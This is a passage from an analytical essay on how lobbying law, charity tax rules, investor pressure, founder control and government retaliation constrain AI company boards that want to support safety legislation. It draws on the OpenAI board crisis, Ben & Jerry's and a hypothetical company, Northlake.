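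Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company generally has to register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 in a quarter on lobbying by its own staff. Outside lobbying firms register their clients separately. Quarterly reports show how much the company spent, which issues and bills it lobbied on, and who did the work. The act mostly doesn't cover advertising aimed at the public. State rules differ, and some require companies to report more.

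Federal law bars Northlake from giving its own money to the bill's sponsor, but the company can pay to run a political action committee. The committee must fund its contributions with voluntary personal donations, mostly from managers and stockholders, and can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

The Constitution protects independent political spending by companies, so Northlake could buy advertisements urging voters to reelect the sponsor. It could not plan the advertisements with the sponsor's campaign, because the spending would then count as an illegal contribution. Offering a legislator money for a vote would be bribery.

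Companies with federal contracts also may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or political committees, including super PACs. Suffolk Construction paid a $34,000 penalty in 2017 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC while it held federal contracts. A parent company may be free to give if a genuinely separate subsidiary holds the contracts and the parent has enough money from other sources to cover the contribution. If Northlake itself sells AI to the federal government, its campaign should not include contributions to super PACs.

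Tax law makes the campaign more expensive without forbidding it. Companies can deduct most ordinary business expenses from taxable income, but not what they spend to influence legislation, elections or the public's views on either. The campaign therefore costs Northlake's stockholders the full $20 million. If the company is profitable, spending the same amount on safety engineers would cost them about $15.8 million after tax, at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. Northlake would also lose the deduction if it lobbied against the bill.

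The board can deal with most of these rules by approving a budget that lists the permitted uses of the money and having an election lawyer check each political payment. Directors do not have to read every advertisement, but they should know whether any of the money is being spent on elections.

### Charities and the OpenAI Foundation

The limits are much tighter if a charity pays for the campaign. An American charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It may lobby, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of its activities. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has this status, while the company itself is an ordinary taxable business.

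"Substantial" has no fixed definition. In a 1955 case, a federal appeals court considered less than 5 percent of an organization's time and effort insubstantial, but later courts have looked more broadly at the circumstances. Many charities can instead choose a test based only on spending. Its limit rises with the charity's budget but stops at $1 million a year, of which no more than $250,000 can go toward urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that chose this test could pay for at most a twentieth of Northlake's campaign in one year.

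A very rich charity might do better under the vaguer test. If it spent $1 billion a year on its programs, a $20 million campaign would be 2 percent of that, which could well count as insubstantial. But a charity that guesses wrong can lose its tax exemption, so its directors would need careful advice.

The OpenAI nonprofit has historically filed its tax returns as a public charity. It would face stricter lobbying rules if it became a private foundation, a category for charities that typically depend on a few donors or on investments. Private foundations owe a penalty tax on nearly all lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly approve it can owe tax too.

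These limits don't normally apply to the OpenAI company, because tax authorities usually treat a business with its own board and real operations as separate from a charity that owns part or all of it. The company can therefore lobby for a licensing law without its spending counting toward the Foundation's limit, and it can spend money on elections within the rules for corporations.

The company's lobbying does not become the Foundation's just because the two boards share most of their directors. The company's political work would be more likely to be attributed to the Foundation if the Foundation ran it day to day, gave the company money for a campaign or used the company to support a candidate. Because the boards overlap, directors who serve on both should keep the two organizations separate by deciding on corporate political spending at the company's meetings and paying for it with the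 company's money.

The Foundation can still do a lot to help a safety bill. Tax law does not count balanced research on legislation as lobbying, even if the research reaches a conclusion, as long as it does not directly urge readers to contact legislators. It also does not count technical advice given in response to a written request from a legislative committee, or asking a government agency to write safety rules under an existing law. The Foundation could publish a study of how licensing would reduce the risk of an accident, and OpenAI could pay for advertisements urging Congress to pass the bill.

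## What holds boards back in practice

A board that is legally free to support a costly safety law can still have good reasons not to. Stockholders can vote directors out, investors can withhold money, employees can leave, rivals can take customers, and a government can cancel contracts. None of them has to prove that a director breached a duty before acting. A hedge fund that would probably lose a lawsuit over Northlake's $20 million campaign could instead ask other stockholders to replace the directors who approved it.

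### A board with no duty to investors

In November 2023, OpenAI's board was about as independent of investors as the law allows. The nonprofit's directors controlled the business and chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter recount that OpenAI had told every investor it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". This board should have had little trouble putting safety ahead of profit if directors' duties to stockholders were the main obstacle.

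OpenAI's board had six members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of them removed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the for-profit company, but it learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. Microsoft publicly supported the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return.

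OpenAI's executives also made a legal argument. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties, saying it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director probably had the better legal argument, since the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, but this did not help the board.

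On November 19 the board refused to take Altman back and appointed another interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and his colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he was one of the four directors who had removed Altman. The board agreed to Altman's return the following night, and only one of the four kept his seat.

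The directors could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff. The employees had money at stake, because Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. They could also leave, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the computing power to continue the work.

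Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes OpenAI as a Microsoft "satellite" from 2019, when Microsoft first invested $1 billion. That exaggerates Microsoft's control, because it could not stop the board from firing Altman. Its power came from being able to offer OpenAI's staff jobs once they were angry about the firing.

The crisis is weaker evidence of how employees would react to a safety law. Safety was apparently not the main reason for the firing, and the directors explained so little that employees had few reasons to side with them. A Northlake board that backed the licensing bill would probably have its chief executive's support.

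### Investors' conditions

Investors can also set conditions before they put money in. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank made new funding for OpenAI conditional on replacing the capped-profit company with one that had no cap. OpenAI removed the cap, which changed how it divided its profits, but it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) attributes that retreat to outside pressure.

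Suppose Northlake needs to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. Investors see the campaign for the licensing bill as a sign that the board will sacrifice profit again, so they offer 1 percent less per share, and Northlake has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. If the investors are wrong about the board, the lower price transfers about $460 million from existing stockholders to new ones, which is 23 times the campaign's budget. A company that could pay for its own growth would avoid this cost, but the leading AI developers keep needing more computing power.

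This gives a company selling shares a reason to sound conventional. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one reader's judgment, and the prospectus also warns about existential risk. But even a company with a public mission has to persuade investors that the mission will not be too expensive.

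### Ben & Jerry's and the right to remove guardians

A company's mission is riskier for investors who cannot vote directors out. Fried and Reiter's main example of mission guardians who could override investors is the board of Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board with nine independent directors who would elect one another. They had authority over the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. The two sides kept their disagreements mostly private for 20 years. By the board's account, its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory.

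In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided to stop ice cream sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and the company announced it would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's license. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for pressing companies to change course, was building a stake in Unilever and advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement two months later.

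By then Unilever had transferred the Israeli business to the manufacturer, who could permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter say the same of OpenAI's directors in 2023. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caution later left to start competing companies.

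The damage to Unilever is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter write that its shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever also reported disappointing results that July, as rising commodity prices reduced its margins. Jope's departure followed a failed takeover bid as well as Peltz's arrival. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The OpenAI example also depends partly on the directors having acted for safety, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other reasons.

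*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, gives nearly the opposite account of Ben & Jerry's, arguing that the danger comes from an unchecked parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's. Later events partly support that view. When Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, the new parent, Magnum, imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court, and if they lose, the independent directors will have proved much easier to remove than people had assumed.

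Still, Fried and Reiter explain well why investors want a way to remove guardians. A company can reward managers for higher profits, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. Investors therefore cannot easily tell whether guardians are making a necessary sacrifice or an expensive mistake. The right to remove guardians limits how much investors can lose.

That right also makes guardians less independent, even if nobody uses it. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike what the guardians are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off". He considers this an advantage, though the paper acknowledges that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back when humanity is at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. That expectation is less reassuring for a safety bill, because the danger is uncertain and outsiders may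 never learn that trustees dropped a campaign.

Suppose Northlake had trustees, and 85 percent of its stockholders could vote to dismiss them. Stockholders would be unlikely to organize a vote over the licensing campaign, which is expected to cost about an eighth of one percent of the company's value. They would be much more likely to organize one over the proposed ban on superintelligence, which would cost them four fifths of that value. Anthropic's investors have apparently lost the power to override its trust, so its trustees have more reason to worry about the founders and employees.

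### Founders who control the vote

A founder with most of the votes does not have to worry about a hedge fund's campaign to replace the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60 percent at Meta, although he owns only about an eighth of its shares, and Elon Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX. Alphabet and Meta give their founders this control through a special class of stock with ten votes per share.

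Meta's spending on virtual reality shows how much freedom this gives a founder. In 2022 its virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion, and Meta's shares fell by almost two thirds. Investors publicly asked for deep cuts. Zuckerberg cut costs elsewhere but kept paying for virtual reality, and the division lost even more the next year. A founder with that much power could easily have Northlake support a licensing law that cost it $2 billion a year, though the founder and the other directors would still owe duties to the company.

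The same votes protect a founder who opposes regulation. Meta opposes review of AI models before release. Even if every other stockholder wanted the company to support it, they could not elect a director without Zuckerberg's consent. Founder control therefore makes a company's position depend heavily on the views of one or two people, and gives other stockholders little chance to correct a mistake.

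Stockholders often accept having little control over a company's leaders. Kate Jackson's blog post *What is the solution to corporate imperialism?* (2026) notes that Tesla's stockholders approved Musk's pay and the company's move to Texas, and that investors bought Anthropic shares despite having almost no say over its directors. It concludes that corporate law is a "mere parchment barrier" against powerful executives. That goes too far, since state attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control. But Jackson has a point that giving stockholders more votes would not necessarily make them restrain a founder.

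### Stockholder proposals on lobbying

Stockholders who cannot replace directors can still put a proposal to a vote. Under federal rules, someone who has owned $2,000 of a listed company's stock for three years can generally have the company include a short proposal in its voting materials. Owners of larger stakes qualify sooner. The votes are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority, though its directors may then lose support at the next election.

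Stockholders have repeatedly filed proposals at Alphabet and Meta asking for more information about lobbying, including payments to trade associations. This information can show whether a company that praises regulation in public is funding a trade group that fights it. At Northlake, a proposal could ask the board to explain how the $20 million campaign would benefit the company, or equally why the board was spending money against the bill.

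Founder control also limits these proposals. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes opposes one, it fails even if every other stockholder supports it. The vote can still embarrass the board when the company publishes the totals, since anyone can subtract the founder's votes and see how the other stockholders voted.

The Securities and Exchange Commission is preparing to return oversight of stockholder proposals to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. For the first time in 80 years, states would have to decide how to handle these proposals, and investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom". A 2025 Texas law already lets some listed companies accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the votes. Those holders must also solicit support from stockholders with at least two thirds of the voting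 power.

If other states follow Texas, boards will hear less from small investors on both sides of AI policy. A board would face fewer complaints for supporting the licensing bill and fewer demands to explain opposing it. Large funds would keep their influence because they can meet the thresholds and speak to directors privately.

### Rivals and free riders

Competition can make even a cautious company relax its own rules. Anthropic used to pause development of a model it might classify as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fried and Reiter. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do society much good, because other companies would quickly take up the profitable projects the guardians rejected.

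This gives a company a reason to want a law that binds its rivals, but not necessarily a reason to pay for the campaign. Suppose licensing would cut the risk of losing the company by 3 percentage points, both for Northlake and for three rivals of the same size. If Northlake's campaign raises the bill's chance of passing by five points, each company gains $135 million on average. But Northlake alone spends the $20 million and faces an expected $150 million in lost government work, so it loses $35 million on average. The four companies together would gain $370 million after these costs.

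Each company would therefore like another to lead the campaign. They could solve the problem by sharing the cost and campaigning together, which antitrust law allows. Joint support might also make retaliation less likely, because a government would find it harder to do without all four suppliers than without one. A rival that hopes to gain from Northlake's political trouble might still refuse to join.

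### Retaliation by the government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of a government imposing a serious penalty on an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its contracts.

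The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

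The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how it could use the company's product, not about a bill. Supporting a licensing law does not limit what the Pentagon can do with a model it has bought, so the government could not use the same security argument against a company that supported one. Florida's treatment of Disney is a closer parallel to retaliation over legislation. Still, the Pentagon case would give a Northlake director reason to worry, because a company can suffer for months while courts decide whether the government acted legally.

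Political pressure can also change who runs a company. Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct and returned less than two weeks later, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (2026). The board's new chair had ruled out his return only days before it happened, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*. President Trump then urged the directors to bring Huang back (Peck, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

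The Nvidia case had nothing to do with safety policy, and the board may have changed its mind for other reasons. Huang's return pleased investors, so political and financial pressure both favored it. But the case suggests that corporate law would do little to stop a board from giving in to political pressure. Nvidia's directors said that senior officials had assured them the reinstatement posed no national security risk. Jackson quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who sees no chance that a Delaware court would fault a board for relying on the president's word. The business judgment rule would similarly protect Northlake's directors if they dropped the licensing campaign to save a government contract.

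### Does legal structure make any difference?

Lévesque examines whether legal structure affects how AI companies behave by comparing the stated purposes of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what they do. OpenAI has changed its structure twice, so she can also compare its behavior under different structures. She finds that the need for money leads all three to put profit first.

Lévesque concludes that structure alone does not make a company keep its public promises. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of her report, Lévesque (2026) adds that going public will weaken the incentive to put the mission first. She also expects it to create openings for stockholder activism and for enforcement under securities law. The retreat from federal oversight of stockholder proposals could close the opening for activism just as the companies go public.

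The comparison is good evidence that no structure guarantees the mission, because a few clear failures are enough to disprove a guarantee. It is much weaker evidence that structure makes no difference. The sample is only three companies, which also differ in their founders, products and customers. Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have been less cautious as an ordinary corporation. OpenAI's structure did change, but its technology, staff and need for money changed too, so its history doesn't isolate the effect of structure either.

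The choice of companies may also bias the result, because all three are industry leaders. A company whose structure made it give up a lot of profit might have fallen behind and been left out. The sample could therefore make companies with a public mission look more commercial than they are on average.

These companies have also sometimes accepted a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though the Pentagon punished it. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 although the company had said it needed a simpler structure to raise money. Attorneys general pushed for this, but they had the power to do so only because OpenAI had begun as a charity and had charitable assets for them to protect. In this case the legal structure clearly mattered, though someone outside the company had to enforce it.

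Anthropic's refusal is harder to interpret. Its limits may have helped it attract researchers and customers who distrust military AI, so it could have expected to recover some of the money. Its founders might also have refused under any legal form. These cases are hard to reconcile with Lévesque's broader claim that the companies ultimately settle any conflict in favor of financial interest, though they do not refute her conclusion about guarantees.

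### Aligned structuring as a remedy

If ordinary structures leave boards exposed to these pressures, legislators could encourage or require AI companies to adopt better ones. Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, calls such designs "aligned structuring" because they are meant to align a company's decisions with the public interest. But he is mostly skeptical of them. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, he argues that a design is worth adopting only if it improves decisions and does not drive away the money and talent that responsible AI companies need.

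One approach is to give control to outsiders with no financial stake, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Weiss points out that people who supply money, computing power or expertise can have great influence without formal votes. Even a completely public-spirited director may give in to them if the company would otherwise fail. Outsiders may also know less about the technology than the founders, so a well-meaning director can miss a danger that an engineer would notice. OpenAI's crisis supports his point about informal power but provides little evidence about directors' technical competence.

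Another approach is to cap investors' profits. Weiss thinks this often fails because a large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to a model or to win a customer for its other products. A cap on Microsoft's return from OpenAI shares, for example, would not limit what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI computing power. Weiss adds that capped investors have less to gain from long-term growth, so they may resist safety spending that lowers the company's value now and pays off later. That seems right for investors who are far below their cap and want to reach it soon, but not for those certain to reach it anyway.

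The last approach is to choose a legal form with broader duties, such as a public benefit corporation. Weiss considers this largely unnecessary, as do the scholars who call that form nearly redundant. He adds that startup investors rarely sue because a reputation for litigation would hurt them in Silicon Valley.

His warning about money and talent is less convincing for the leading companies. Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and OpenAI raised enormous sums while a nonprofit controlled it. The warning may apply better to startups that investors are less eager to fund. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, did not give their own new companies mission guardians. But two founders' choices are weak evidence, and both had just lived through OpenAI's crisis.

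Weiss advises policymakers to look past a company's formal structure and find out who actually has power over it. This is sensible but harder to write into law than a requirement to become a public benefit corporation. To find out whether Northlake's directors were free to support the licensing bill, a regulator would need to see the company's contracts for computing power, the conditions attached to its funding and how much of its staff's pay was in stock, as well as its charter.
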